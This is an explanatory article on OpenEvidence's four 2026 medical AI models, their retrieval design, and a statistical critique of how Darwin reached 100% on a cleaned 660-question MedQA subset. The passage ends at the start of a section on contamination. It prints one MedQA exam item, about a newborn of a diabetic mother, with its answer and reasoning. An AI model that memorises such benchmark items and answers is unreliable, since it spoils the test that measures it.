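# OpenEvidence's four medical AI models and Darwin's perfect score on MedQA

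## The four models and how they answer questions

On 3 September 2026 OpenEvidence, a Miami company whose AI search service answers medical questions for doctors, nurses and other clinicians, released four AI models under the names Osler, Sackett, Snow and Darwin. Each relies on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to questions put in ordinary language. US clinicians can use Osler, Sackett and Snow for free once the company has verified who they are. Darwin, in the company's view the most advanced of the four, is open only to researchers and partner institutions that apply for it. It is also the model that answered every question correctly on MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and developers use benchmarks to compare AI models.)

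For clinicians who already used the service, the release changed the ordinary search and gave them more speeds to choose from. Osler replaced the model behind the standard answers, and Snow replaced a slower research tool called DeepConsult, as van Weelie noted in *OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models* (2026). Sackett's speed is between theirs.

### The company and its users

Daniel Nadler, the chief executive, and Zachary Ziegler, the chief technology officer, founded OpenEvidence to address the volume of medical publishing. Fierce Healthcare's investor conference report, *JPM26* (2026), gives the founding year as 2022, while *OpenEvidence*, a company profile by the investment researcher Sacra, gives 2021. Nadler had earlier founded Kensho Technologies, which S&P Global bought for $700 million. When OpenEvidence announced a funding round in January 2026, he estimated that a doctor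 would need nine hours a day to read just the new evidence in the ten leading journals and the latest changes to one specialty's guidelines.

By September 2026 the service had 1.12 million verified US users, including physicians, nurses, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Nadler said they made over 40 million queries in 30 days. The company had counted about 18 million "clinical consultations" in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. If a consultation is the same unit as a query, monthly use more than doubled in eight months.

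*How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (Common Sense Family Doctor, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA* article in which Vishal Patel and colleagues described more than 270 million queries that over 950,000 US clinicians submitted between January 2024 and June 2026. Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned a decision about a particular patient. The rest ranged from general clinical knowledge to insurance appeal letters and teaching materials. Many physicians asked about matters outside their own specialty, where they have less chance of spotting a wrong answer. Among surgeons, 70% of queries were on non-surgical topics.

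OpenEvidence is free to use and funded by advertising from makers of drugs and medical devices, who sell some of the products its answers give advice on. Sacra reports that ad prices reach $1,000 or more per thousand views. It estimates annualized revenue at $300 million in July 2026, twice the figure for the end of 2025. A funding round in early September 2026 valued the company at $15 billion, up from $12 billion in January 2026 and $1 billion in February 2025.

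OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are specialized clinical tools, meaning AI products built for clinicians. UpToDate Expert AI is part of an older reference service that the publisher Wolters Kluwer sells mostly to institutions. General-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are LLMs built for all subjects. The distinction has become less clear since April 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which, like OpenEvidence, is free to clinicians who verify their status.

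Nadler credits much of the company's growth to its library, and has compared his approach to medical publishers with Apple's approach to music through iTunes. OpenEvidence has agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and its 11 specialty journals, the American College of Cardiology, and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. It also licenses the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN).

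### From a question to a cited answer

OpenEvidence uses its library for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a document collection and then writes its answer from what it found. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of studies of the earlier product up to January 2026, describes it this way. An LLM without retrieval can draw only on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It lacks information about trials published after its training ended, and it cannot reliably name the source of a given sentence. Retrieval adds the relevant text to the LLM's input before it writes its answer.

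One of Sacra's examples of a question for the service is which antibiotic is best for a patient with cerebral palsy and pneumonia who depends on a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe.

Clinicians first verify their identity with a US provider number or a hospital email address, then type their question much as they would ask a colleague. Some hospitals have connected OpenEvidence to their electronic health records, so the query can include details the clinician didn't type. At Cedars-Sinai, which deployed the service in May 2026, clinicians can search the literature against a patient's earlier procedures, other illnesses, medicines and allergies, which the system takes from the record. For the pneumonia patient, a penicillin allergy could then affect the search even if the clinician forgot to mention it.

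**The search.** According to Sacra, the retrieval engine looks only at licensed medical content such as journals, specialty guidelines and drug labels. OpenEvidence has not disclosed how it matches a question to a passage, but systems of this kind usually combine two methods. Keyword search finds passages that contain the words of the question, "tracheostomy" for instance. Semantic search finds passages with a similar meaning. For this, a model converts every passage in the collection into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the model converts it too, and the system compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*:

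similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as the texts have less in common. A passage about "children with long-term artificial airways" can score high on the pneumonia question even though it doesn't contain the word "tracheostomy".

A search may return far more passages than an LLM can use well, so the system ranks them and keeps the best. For the pneumonia patient, a national guideline on pneumonia in otherwise healthy adults is highly authoritative and matches the main word of the question, but its recommendations are for people without an artificial airway. A small study of tracheostomy patients, whose airways often harbour different bacteria, is weaker evidence but fits the case much better. Any ranking has to weigh how closely a source fits the case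 against how strong the study is and when it was published. OpenEvidence has not disclosed how it weights these factors.

The LLM receives the question, the top passages and an instruction to answer from them. It writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the probability of each next piece depends on the question, the passages and the text so far. If several of the retrieved studies favour a drug that works against *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium common in tracheostomies, the LLM is much more likely to recommend such a drug. It could still recommend something else, because what it learned in training also influences the answer and because it can misread a passage.

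OpenEvidence places references next to the statements they are meant to support, and tapping one opens the study's abstract or the guideline paragraph. The references are nearly always real. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that the service returned to 150 standard prompts, an average of 33 per prompt. It confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. One would hope for this from retrieval, since the system can copy a reference from the document it has found instead of composing one. The study gives no separate results for Osler, Sackett, Snow or Darwin, and it did not test whether the references support the clinical claims beside them.

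Since July 2026, clinicians can also see how strong the cited evidence is through a feature called EvidenceGrade, which rates it from A (strong) to D (minimal) (OpenEvidence, 2026). The evidence cited for the pneumonia question could well get a low grade, because large trials seldom enrol such patients.

RAG allows the collection to grow without retraining the LLM. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (4 August 2026) describes an agreement that lets physicians retrieve and cite Springer Nature's peer-reviewed content in OpenEvidence. The agreement took effect the next day.

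### Osler, Sackett and Snow

The three public models follow this same sequence and differ in how often they go through it. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* and Fierce Healthcare give these details:

| Model | Time to answer | How it works | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osler | about 5 seconds | fastest search; the default model | questions during a patient visit |
| Sackett | about 30 seconds | more rounds of search; may ask the clinician for clarification | questions that turn on the weight of the evidence |
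| Snow | about 5 minutes | multiple rounds of search, then a full report | complex cases and questions on which the evidence is unsettled |

The models' names fit their uses. William Osler brought medical teaching to the bedside, David Sackett founded evidence-based medicine, and John Snow traced an 1854 cholera outbreak to a water pump.

Further rounds of searching help because the first search often shows what the question left out. On the pneumonia case, Osler would have to answer from the clinician's one sentence. A model that can pause for clarification might find that study results differ depending on which bacteria the patient has carried before, and ask for the result of the last airway culture. It can then search again for that organism and compare the drugs that act on it. A report like Snow's can also cover other diagnoses that would explain the symptoms, or the interaction between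 a candidate antibiotic and the patient's seizure medicine.

A model's speed determines whether a physician can get an answer while the patient is still in the room. Around the turn of the century, John Ely and colleagues observed 103 family physicians and recorded 1,101 of their questions during care. According to Common Sense Family Doctor, the physicians looked for answers to only 36% of these questions and spent less than two minutes searching on average. In a 2022 study of 31 generalist physicians, online resources could answer 93% of clinical questions, but for 32% of questions the search took more than five minutes, too long to be useful during a visit. Osler and Sackett answer in well under two minutes. Snow takes longer, so it is better suited to preparing for a difficult case than to use during a visit.

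Snow's predecessor, DeepConsult, gives some idea of what Snow does during the longer wait. OpenEvidence (2025) announced DeepConsult's wide release in July 2025 and called it the first AI agent built for physicians. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps without direction at each one. DeepConsult analysed hundreds of studies in parallel, checked them against one another and wrote a research report. Each run took over 100 times the computing power and cost of a standard OpenEvidence search, according to Healthcare Digital's *OpenEvidence*. The company has not given a comparable figure for Snow.

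OpenEvidence says it holds all its models to the same standard of clinical accuracy, and that they differ only in how long they think and how deeply they search. A clinician who picks Osler would then give up depth but not accuracy. This is a strong claim, but the only test scores OpenEvidence published with the release are Darwin's, as van Weelie points out. The launch results don't show how often Osler is wrong, or whether Sackett's extra 25 seconds make an error less likely.

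### Darwin and its place in the family

OpenEvidence built Darwin to support clinical reasoning in the hardest cases and in research. It is a research preview, a version opened to a limited group before any general release. Its users so far include the National Organization for Rare Disorders, research collaborators, and academic researchers who study AI. The company doesn't offer it to ordinary users because it considers the model's capabilities dual-use, meaning they could be used for harm as well as good.

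So clinicians on the platform do not get their answers from Darwin, the model with the perfect score. In the announcement that Fierce Healthcare quotes, OpenEvidence promised that Darwin's capabilities would pass "model by model, into Osler, Sackett, and Snow" as its partners validate the safeguards, but it gave no dates. No report of such a transfer had come to light by early December 2026, and until one does, Darwin's results are not evidence about the answers that Osler, Sackett or Snow give.

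Since the launch, OpenEvidence has mostly announced ways to reach more users. On 28 September it announced a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to bring its service to physicians in low- and middle-income countries (Landi, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*, 2026). In November Apple opened a study of a health chatbot for up to 200,000 people, with OpenEvidence supplying the answers (Loading Dose AI, *The demo works. That's the easy part*, 2026). On 3 December OpenEvidence offered every US hospital and health system free integration with their electronic health records (Hughes, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, 2026). If hospitals accept, queries will routinely include data from the patient's record, as they now do at only a few large centres.

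### Specialist models and the "conductor"

Besides retrieval, OpenEvidence has described a collection of proprietary models, each devoted to one clinical sub-specialty. According to its January 2026 funding announcement, a central "conductor" AI sends every question to the most relevant model.

Nadler explained the reasoning behind this at the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference the same month. Some patients have several conditions at once, and the right treatment depends on how the conditions and their treatments affect one another. Nadler argued that no single lookup will provide the answer, because the knowledge lies in how specialists reason and not in any one document. Nadler proposed training one AI on the reasoning of neurologists and another on that of dermatologists, then having the two deliberate over the patient, as a team in a large hospital would.

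Routing and deliberation are different designs, though. A conductor that routes the pneumonia question to a model for lung disease gets back only that model's answer. In a deliberation, models for lung disease, infection and neurology would all work on the same patient's case, and the system would need a way to settle their disagreements. Nadler called this collaboration the hard technical part, and Fierce Healthcare reported it as a plan.

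It is unclear how much of the design was running when the four models came out. The January announcement described the conductor in the present tense, but at the conference Nadler said the ensemble might still "get built out". By September he could cite one specialist agent, for oncology, which contained the NCCN's treatment algorithms. It was about to gain OncoKB, a database from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center that rates which genetic changes in a tumour can guide treatment. Agents for genetics, cardiology and neurology were to follow "in the near future". Oncology probably came first, and the rest was probably unfinished at the launch. It is also unclear how the agents relate to the new models, for example whether Osler consults the oncology agent within its five seconds or only the slower models do.

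OpenEvidence has preferred specialist models since its beginnings. In April 2023, its founding team published the paper *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* with scientists from MIT, Harvard Medical School and two hospitals. It found that relatively small models specialized for clinical text can substantially outperform larger ones trained on general text. Contrary Research's profile of the company treats this finding as central to how OpenEvidence set itself apart technically.

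The paper is weak support for the 2026 models. It dealt with text such as patient notes and discharge summaries, whereas Osler and the other OpenEvidence models answer questions from the published literature. The general-purpose models in its comparison were also those of early 2023. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 comparison in which much newer general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) outperformed the earlier OpenEvidence product and UpToDate Expert AI. Neither study included the four September models, so neither settles how they compare with general-purpose models.

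### What OpenEvidence has not disclosed

OpenEvidence has not disclosed which LLM underlies any of the four models, how large it is, or what data it was trained on. It also has not said whether the four share a single LLM and differ only in how long they run, or whether Darwin is a separate, larger system.

The most specific statement about training came in January 2026, eight months before the release, when OpenEvidence wrote that its AI was trained only on medical journals and medical data and not on the entire internet. Sacra describes the component that writes the answers as a "medical-tuned" LLM, which ordinarily means a general model with further training on medical text. Both descriptions can be right if the company's statement covers only the training that OpenEvidence did itself, and not the training of the model it started with. This reading is plausible because the medical literature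 is small compared with the trillions of words that developers use to train a leading LLM from scratch, but the company has not confirmed it. The partnership with Anthropic, which Landi reported as an effort to widen access for physicians abroad, does not show that Claude is the underlying model.

Such nondisclosure is common among makers of clinical AI, and CED Clinic lists undisclosed proprietary architectures as a transparency problem for specialized tools in general. It makes good and bad results harder to explain. An accurate answer from OpenEvidence might be due to specialist training, the licensed library, or simply a strong general LLM with time to search. One could separate these factors by giving a general-purpose model the passages Osler retrieved for a question and comparing the two answers, but this requires access to the retrieval engine, which only OpenEvidence can grant.

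## The MedQA exam questions and how Darwin reached 100%

The questions Darwin answered to get its perfect score have been public since 2020. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA as a test for systems that, like OpenEvidence, search a document collection before they answer. Comparable multiple-choice tests covered elementary or middle school science. Jin and colleagues wanted questions that require professional knowledge, so they used questions from the exams that doctors take.

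### Where the questions came from

MedQA contains 61,097 multiple-choice questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A model's "MedQA score" is usually its score on the US part, which has 12,723 questions in English. Jin and colleagues scraped these from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that help medical students prepare for the licensing exam. They describe the whole collection as a mixture of real exam questions and mock tests, all free to read online. The US part probably consists mainly of practice questions, and OpenEvidence (2023) described it that way.

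The researchers removed duplicate questions and randomly split the rest into about 80% for training models, 10% for checking them during development, and 10% for the final test. The US test set has 1,273 questions.

They also shuffled the answer options of each US question and deleted one wrong option at random to stay within the fair-use rules of copyright law. Each question was left with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on average, compared with 20% for five options.

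A model's score is its accuracy:

accuracy = (answers that match the official key) / (number of questions)

Every question counts the same, so each is worth about 0.08 percentage points on the full test set. Accuracy measures agreement with the answer key, so if the key is wrong, a model that gives the medically correct answer loses the point.

### A question about a newborn

Almost all the US questions describe a patient. Jin and colleagues sampled 100 of them, and 98 set out a case and asked for something like the diagnosis, the next test or the underlying mechanism. The other two asked for a single fact, as did 75 of 100 sampled questions from mainland China.

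One example in the paper is about a newborn boy whose mother has type 2 diabetes. Her blood sugar stayed too high during the pregnancy even after she started insulin, and doctors delivered the baby by caesarean section because she had severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. He weighs 9 pounds 6 ounces (about 4.25 kg). An hour later he is jittery and rather cold. He fails to latch at his first feed, shakes his arms and legs for 20 seconds and then becomes lethargic. Test-takers must choose the most likely cause from five options: insulin from the mother crossing the placenta, an excess of insulin-producing cells in the baby's pancreas, an infection, an inborn error of metabolism, or a disorder of the brain.

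The first step is to recognize low blood sugar, which is common in babies of diabetic mothers and can cause jitteriness and seizures, and the second is to explain it. Glucose crosses the placenta easily but insulin largely doesn't, so the baby had to rely on his own insulin to control the high blood sugar he got from his mother, and his pancreas grew extra insulin-producing cells. The extra insulin also made him large. At birth he stopped receiving sugar from his mother but kept producing insulin, so his blood sugar fell. The answer is the excess of insulin-producing cells.

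Two wrong options are tempting. The mother was taking insulin, so a candidate who doesn't remember what crosses the placenta may choose the first. She had also tested positive for group B streptococcus, a common cause of infection in newborns. Jin and colleagues print this question with five options. A question like it becomes easier if the random deletion removes the most tempting wrong option.

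The best system in 2020, a language model trained on biomedical papers called BioBERT-Large, scored only 36.7% on such questions. A keyword search that picked the option with the best match in a set of textbooks scored 36.1%.

Most of the difficulty was in finding the relevant passages. Jin and colleagues supplied 18 English-language textbooks, and two medical experts judged that these held enough evidence to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions. But when doctors looked at the 25 top-ranked passages for each of 100 questions, they found complete evidence for only 24 questions and none for 68. For the question about the newborn, the search returned passages on managing the mother's diabetes, because most of the question describes her.

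The paper gives no human score for comparison. Jin and colleagues explained that the best medical students earn almost full marks while the weakest fail.

### How MedQA differs from the licensing exam

Future doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three steps over several years. Students generally take Step 1, on sciences such as anatomy and pharmacology, after their second year of medical school. Step 2 tests the clinical knowledge needed to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 comes after the first year of residency and covers what a doctor needs to practise unsupervised. The passing grade is about 60%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*.

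In 2023 OpenEvidence argued that the sample exam on the official USMLE website was a better measure than MedQA. The sample exam usually has five options per question, and a committee of physicians makes sure that its style and content match the real exam. Roughly half the MedQA questions that OpenEvidence looked at were labeled Step 1, and the labels on the rest did not distinguish between Steps 2 and 3. A model that was unusually strong in basic science could therefore do better on MedQA than on the USMLE as a whole. MedQA might also contain too many questions on some topics. OpenEvidence concluded that learning how MedQA scores relate to USMLE performance would take further analysis.

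Both of the company's earlier exam records come from this sample exam. In July 2023 it announced the first AI to score over 90% on the USMLE. The test used 325 questions from the 2022 sample exam (94 from Step 1, 109 from Step 2 and 122 from Step 3) and left out every question with an image. OpenEvidence took the questions from spreadsheets Kung and colleagues had prepared for a study of ChatGPT, and corrected one recording error in them.

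OpenEvidence also advertised 31% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, although it acknowledged in its notes on method that the two could not be compared directly. Google had published only a MedQA score for Med-PaLM 2, and the 31% apparently comes from comparing scores on two different exams. Med-PaLM 2 got 13.5% of the MedQA questions wrong. Reducing that by 31% gives an error rate of 9.3%, or a score of 90.7%, which fits "over 90%".

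In August 2025, OpenEvidence announced its second record, the first perfect score on the USMLE. Discoveries in Health Policy's *OpenEvidence (AI for Docs) Gets 100% on US Medical Licensing Exam* (2025) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 97%, according to OpenEvidence's own evaluation. The company again used the Kung dataset without the image questions, but this time it also changed the official answer to one Step 3 question, about the antidepressant bupropion. Seven independent psychiatrists agreed with the AI's answer, and OpenEvidence cited the drug's official US label in support. Under the original answer key, the AI would have missed that question and scored 99.7% (324 of 325).

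No AI system sat the licensing exam itself in either case. The 2025 result is also not the only one of its kind, since System Health, which sells a competing medical answer service, reports perfect USMLE scores too. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported a different record on 8 September 2026, the first 100% on MedQA.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

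Most of the scores below are for MedQA, but those from 2025 are for the USMLE sample exam.

| Date | Model | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-Large | MedQA, full test set | 36.7% |
| 2022 | Med-PaLM | MedQA, full test set | about 67% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | MedQA, full test set | 86.5% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | MedQA, full test set | 90.2% |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini | MedQA, full test set | 91.1% |
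| 2025 | GPT-5 | USMLE sample exam | 97% |
| 2025 | OpenEvidence | USMLE sample exam, one answer changed | 100% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 500 MedQA questions | 97.4% |
| 2026 | Darwin | 660 MedQA questions | 100% |

Training on medical material was one way to raise the score. Google trained Med-PaLM 2 partly on MedQA's own training questions, which is a normal use of them. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, later scored higher using Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method.

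Google then took the lead again with Med-Gemini, which Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, allowed to search the web when it was unsure of an answer. The model first reasons through a question several times, and the system counts how often it arrives at each option. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attempts that end in option *i*, the uncertainty is the Shannon entropy:

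*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

*H* is 0 when every attempt gives the same answer and 1 when the attempts split evenly between two options. If *H* exceeds a threshold, the model writes three search queries meant to resolve the disagreement, reads the results and tries again. On the newborn question, the attempts might split between the mother's insulin and the baby's own. It would then help to search for whether insulin crosses the placenta. Over successive rounds of search, Med-Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.2% to 91.1%.

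By 2026 the best general-purpose models scored close to the maximum the unedited questions allow. The 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which such models outperformed the earlier OpenEvidence product included 500 MedQA questions, according to the newsletter *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026). Its publisher, Darwin Research, has no connection to the model Darwin. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 487 of the 500 questions correctly, and System Health reports the same result for its own product.

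A score of 97.4% may be close to the limit because some of the official answers are wrong. Saab and colleagues had physicians recheck the test set and concluded that about 2.9% of the questions had these label errors. A model that always gave the medically correct answer would be marked wrong on those questions and score about 97%. If the 500 questions contained the same share of label errors, a model could do better only by sometimes agreeing with a wrong official answer. To find out whether a model makes any real mistakes on MedQA, a developer has to clean up the questions first.

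### From 1,273 questions to 660

OpenEvidence tested Darwin on a cleaned version of MedQA. Physicians had previously re-annotated the 1,273 test questions and recorded each one's faults, and OpenEvidence excluded those that were ambiguous, lacked information or had label errors. Then, in August 2026, three OpenEvidence physicians reviewed every question that any of the evaluated models had missed. This left 660 questions, 52% of the test set.

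Scraping text from websites naturally leaves out information. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), a study for which medical students screened several sets of exam questions, gives an example from MedQA. In the question, a family physician refers a 60-year-old man to a dermatologist for a rare skin inflammation that has not responded to corticosteroids. The original question came with a figure, but MedQA contains only the text, so even a dermatologist lacks information essential to the diagnosis.

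The same study gives a clear example of a label error, though from a different set of questions. The answer key lists the ninth cranial nerve as the one associated with chewing, but the correct answer is the fifth. Some wrong answers in MedQA's key may once have been right, since medical advice changes, and Saab and colleagues warn that some official answers could be out of date. A question is ambiguous if more than one of its options is correct.

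The most likely source of the re-annotations is Saab and colleagues, although nothing confirms that OpenEvidence used their work. Saab and colleagues recruited at least three US physicians for each of the 1,273 questions. The physicians answered the question, judged the official answer and noted any missing information. Their work covers the same test set and the same three kinds of fault as the re-annotations OpenEvidence used.

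How many questions such a check removes depends on how many physicians have to agree. Saab and colleagues repeatedly drew committees of three at random from the physicians who had rated a question, and counted the committees' votes. The same physician can be drawn more than once in this kind of sampling. If a share *p* of the raters find fault with a question, the chance that a committee rejects it is:

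- *p*³ if the vote must be unanimous
- *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) if a majority is enough

For a question that one physician in three objects to, the chance is about 4% under the first rule and 26% under the second.

Under the unanimous rule, the committees rejected 7.4% of the questions: 3.8% for missing information, 2.9% for label errors and 0.7% for ambiguity. That would leave about 1,179 questions. Under the majority rule, they rejected up to 20.9%, which would leave about 1,007. OpenEvidence removed 613 questions, or 48%, which left 660.

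The second review is unlikely to account for the difference, because it covered only questions that a model had missed. Getting from 1,007 questions to 660 means removing 347. If OpenEvidence began with the 1,007 and evaluated only Darwin and the three models it reported alongside, and each missed as many as 5%, together they would have missed at most about 200 different questions. The total would probably be far fewer, because strong models tend to miss the same faulty questions. If the re-annotations were those of Saab and colleagues, OpenEvidence must have applied a stricter rule than a majority vote.

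One such rule would be to drop any question that even one physician objects to. This could easily remove half the test set. If three physicians each objected independently to one question in five, 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) would draw at least one objection. The rule is a safe way to remove bad questions, but it also removes sound ones that one physician misread or got wrong, and those are likely to be harder than average.

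The Med-Gemini results suggest that many of the questions physicians object to are still answerable. Removing the 7.4% raised the model's accuracy only from 91.1% to 91.8%, and removing the 20.9% raised it to 92.9%. These figures imply that Med-Gemini gave the official answer to more than four-fifths of the removed questions. Its errors were about twice as common on those questions as on the rest, so the physicians did find real problems.

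The number of questions that the three OpenEvidence physicians removed or relabelled in the second review is unknown, but the final results limit what it could be. The physicians cannot have removed every question that a model missed, because then all the models would have scored 100%. At least six missed questions stayed in the test. Darwin missed none of the questions that remained. If it got any wrong before the review, and OpenEvidence did not run it again, the physicians must have removed those questions or changed their official answers.

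### The results on the 660 questions

TechTarget gives the scores of Darwin and three comparison models, which are models that OpenEvidence ran on the same test so that Darwin's score could be set against theirs. The numbers of questions follow from the percentages:

| Model | Developer | Correct | Missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | OpenEvidence | 660 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 658 | 2 | 99.7% |
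| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 655 | 5 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 654 | 6 | 99.1% |

Darwin answered two more questions correctly than the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Together, the three comparison models missed between 6 and 13 different questions, depending on how much their errors overlap, or at most 2% of the test. All three gave the same answers as Darwin on the rest.

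OpenEvidence is publishing Darwin's explanation for every answer along with the results, according to van Weelie. It did the same for the sample exam in 2025. The explanations let physicians check the reasoning as well as the answer. On the question about the newborn, for example, a model could pick the right option based on the false premise that the mother's insulin had crossed the placenta. That answer would be scored as correct, but a physician who read the explanation would see the mistake.

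## What a perfect score on 660 questions shows

A model can answer 660 questions without a mistake and still make mistakes, as long as they are rare. The size of the test limits how common they can be. Suppose Darwin has a fixed chance *p* of missing a question of this kind. Its chance of getting all 660 right is then (1 − *p*)⁶⁶⁰. If *p* were 1%, that chance would be about 1 in 760, so an error rate of 1% is hard to believe. Statisticians conventionally rule out every value of *p* that would give the observed result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is:

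*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/660) ≈ 0.0045

So one can say with 95% confidence that Darwin misses fewer than 0.45% of such questions, or about one in 220.

The calculation applies only to four-option exam questions in text form that OpenEvidence kept when it cleaned the test. The score doesn't measure Darwin's performance on the 613 questions that OpenEvidence removed. The calculation also assumes that Darwin's error rate is fixed, but an LLM can answer the same question differently when asked again. It is unclear whether Darwin answered each question once or several times.

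### Darwin's lead over the comparison models

Claude Fable 5 missed two of the 660 questions, an error rate of 0.30%. That is below the 0.45% limit for Darwin, so the two models could be equally good. A model with a true error rate of 0.30% would still get a perfect score about 13% of the time. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's observed error rate of 0.91% would do so only about once in 400 attempts.

Since all the models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise. The exact McNemar test ignores every question that both models got right or both got wrong, because it can't show which model is better. It counts only the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the two models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. Darwin missed nothing, so all of them favour Darwin. The chance that *n* tosses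 all land the same way, whichever way that is, is:

*p*-value = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

A small *p*-value means that equally good models would rarely produce so lopsided a result, and researchers usually ask for less than 0.05. OpenEvidence made three comparisons, which gives chance three opportunities to produce a striking result. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies each *p*-value by three. With the numbers of misses that follow from the scores in TechTarget, the results are:

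| Comparison model | Questions only Darwin got right | *p*-value | Corrected *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Before the correction, only Darwin's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is statistically significant by the usual threshold. After the correction, none of its leads are, because a comparison model would have had to miss at least seven questions. Darwin may well be the better model, but this test could not show it, because its competitors answered at least 99% of the questions correctly.

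### Why the test needed repair

Some of MedQA's answer labels are wrong, so a doctor who answered every original question correctly would score only about 97%. OpenEvidence had to clean up the questions before a score of 100% could be a good sign. A perfect score on the original test would most likely mean that the model had memorized the answer key, because it would have to give the wrong answer everywhere the key does.

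When current models all disagree with the answer key on a question, most of them usually choose the same answer. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on all 1,273 MedQA questions and on three other medical benchmarks. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the best MedQA score, 94.7%. Across the four benchmarks, the study's twelve main models all missed the same 107 questions, 12 of them from MedQA. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer that the key marks wrong. Models that were guessing would have spread their answers over the options.

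The researchers then used a newer LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit these 107 questions, and it flagged the official answer as wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65. It also flagged problems with another 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. No physician confirmed these assessments, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Still, removing all 125 questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models, so a faulty answer key mostly affects how high the scores can go.

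Ambiguous questions are harder to fix than questions with a wrong answer key. Most MedQA questions ask for the "best" or "most likely" option, so ambiguity is a matter of degree. After Saab and colleagues excluded the questions with label errors or missing information, their physicians still selected an average of 1.065 options per question. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about which questions to keep.

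### The effect of reviewing only missed questions

In the last stage of its cleaning, OpenEvidence reviewed only questions that at least one of the evaluated models had missed. This raises scores even if the reviewers make no mistakes, because they never see a faulty question that every model answered "correctly".

Suppose a test has 700 questions and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A model answers the other 680 correctly. On 12 of the 20 questions with wrong keys, it gives the medically correct answer and loses the point. On the remaining 8, it gives the same wrong answer as the key and gets the point.

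| Stage | Marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | 688 of 700 | 98.3% |
| Physicians correct the key on the 12 missed questions | 700 of 700 | 100% |
| Physicians correct the key on all 20 faulty questions | 692 of 700 | 98.9% |

The model gets a perfect score even though eight of its answers are medically wrong. If the physicians deleted the 12 questions instead of correcting them, the model would still score 100%, and the eight wrong answers would still count as right.

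The real effect is probably smaller than in this example. Physicians had already checked all 1,273 questions without regard to the models' answers, and OpenEvidence's strict cleaning removed almost half of them. A remaining wrong answer would also have escaped the second review only if every evaluated model had given it. Perhaps only a handful of faulty questions are left, but Darwin's lead is also that small.

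Darwin was one of the evaluated models, so its misses should have triggered a review, as any other model's would. The number of these misses is unknown. It is also unclear whether the three physicians, who work for OpenEvidence, could see which model gave each answer. A reviewer who knows that the company's own model chose option C may look harder for a reason to accept it.

Other physicians might have kept a question that these physicians removed, and one such question could weaken the result. If Darwin had missed it and GPT-5.6 Sol had answered it correctly, Darwin's score would be 660 out of 661. The upper limit on its error rate would rise from 0.45% to 0.72%, and the uncorrected *p*-value against GPT-5.6 Sol would rise from 0.03 to 0.125.

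OpenEvidence could settle most of this with little effort. It could mix the missed questions with a random sample of those that no model missed, hide the models' names and answers, and ask outside physicians to check the whole set for faults. It could then use the faults found in the random sample to estimate how many remain in the rest of the test.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

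Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. It is a serious possibility for MedQA, because the questions have been online for years and developers train LLMs on huge amounts of web text.

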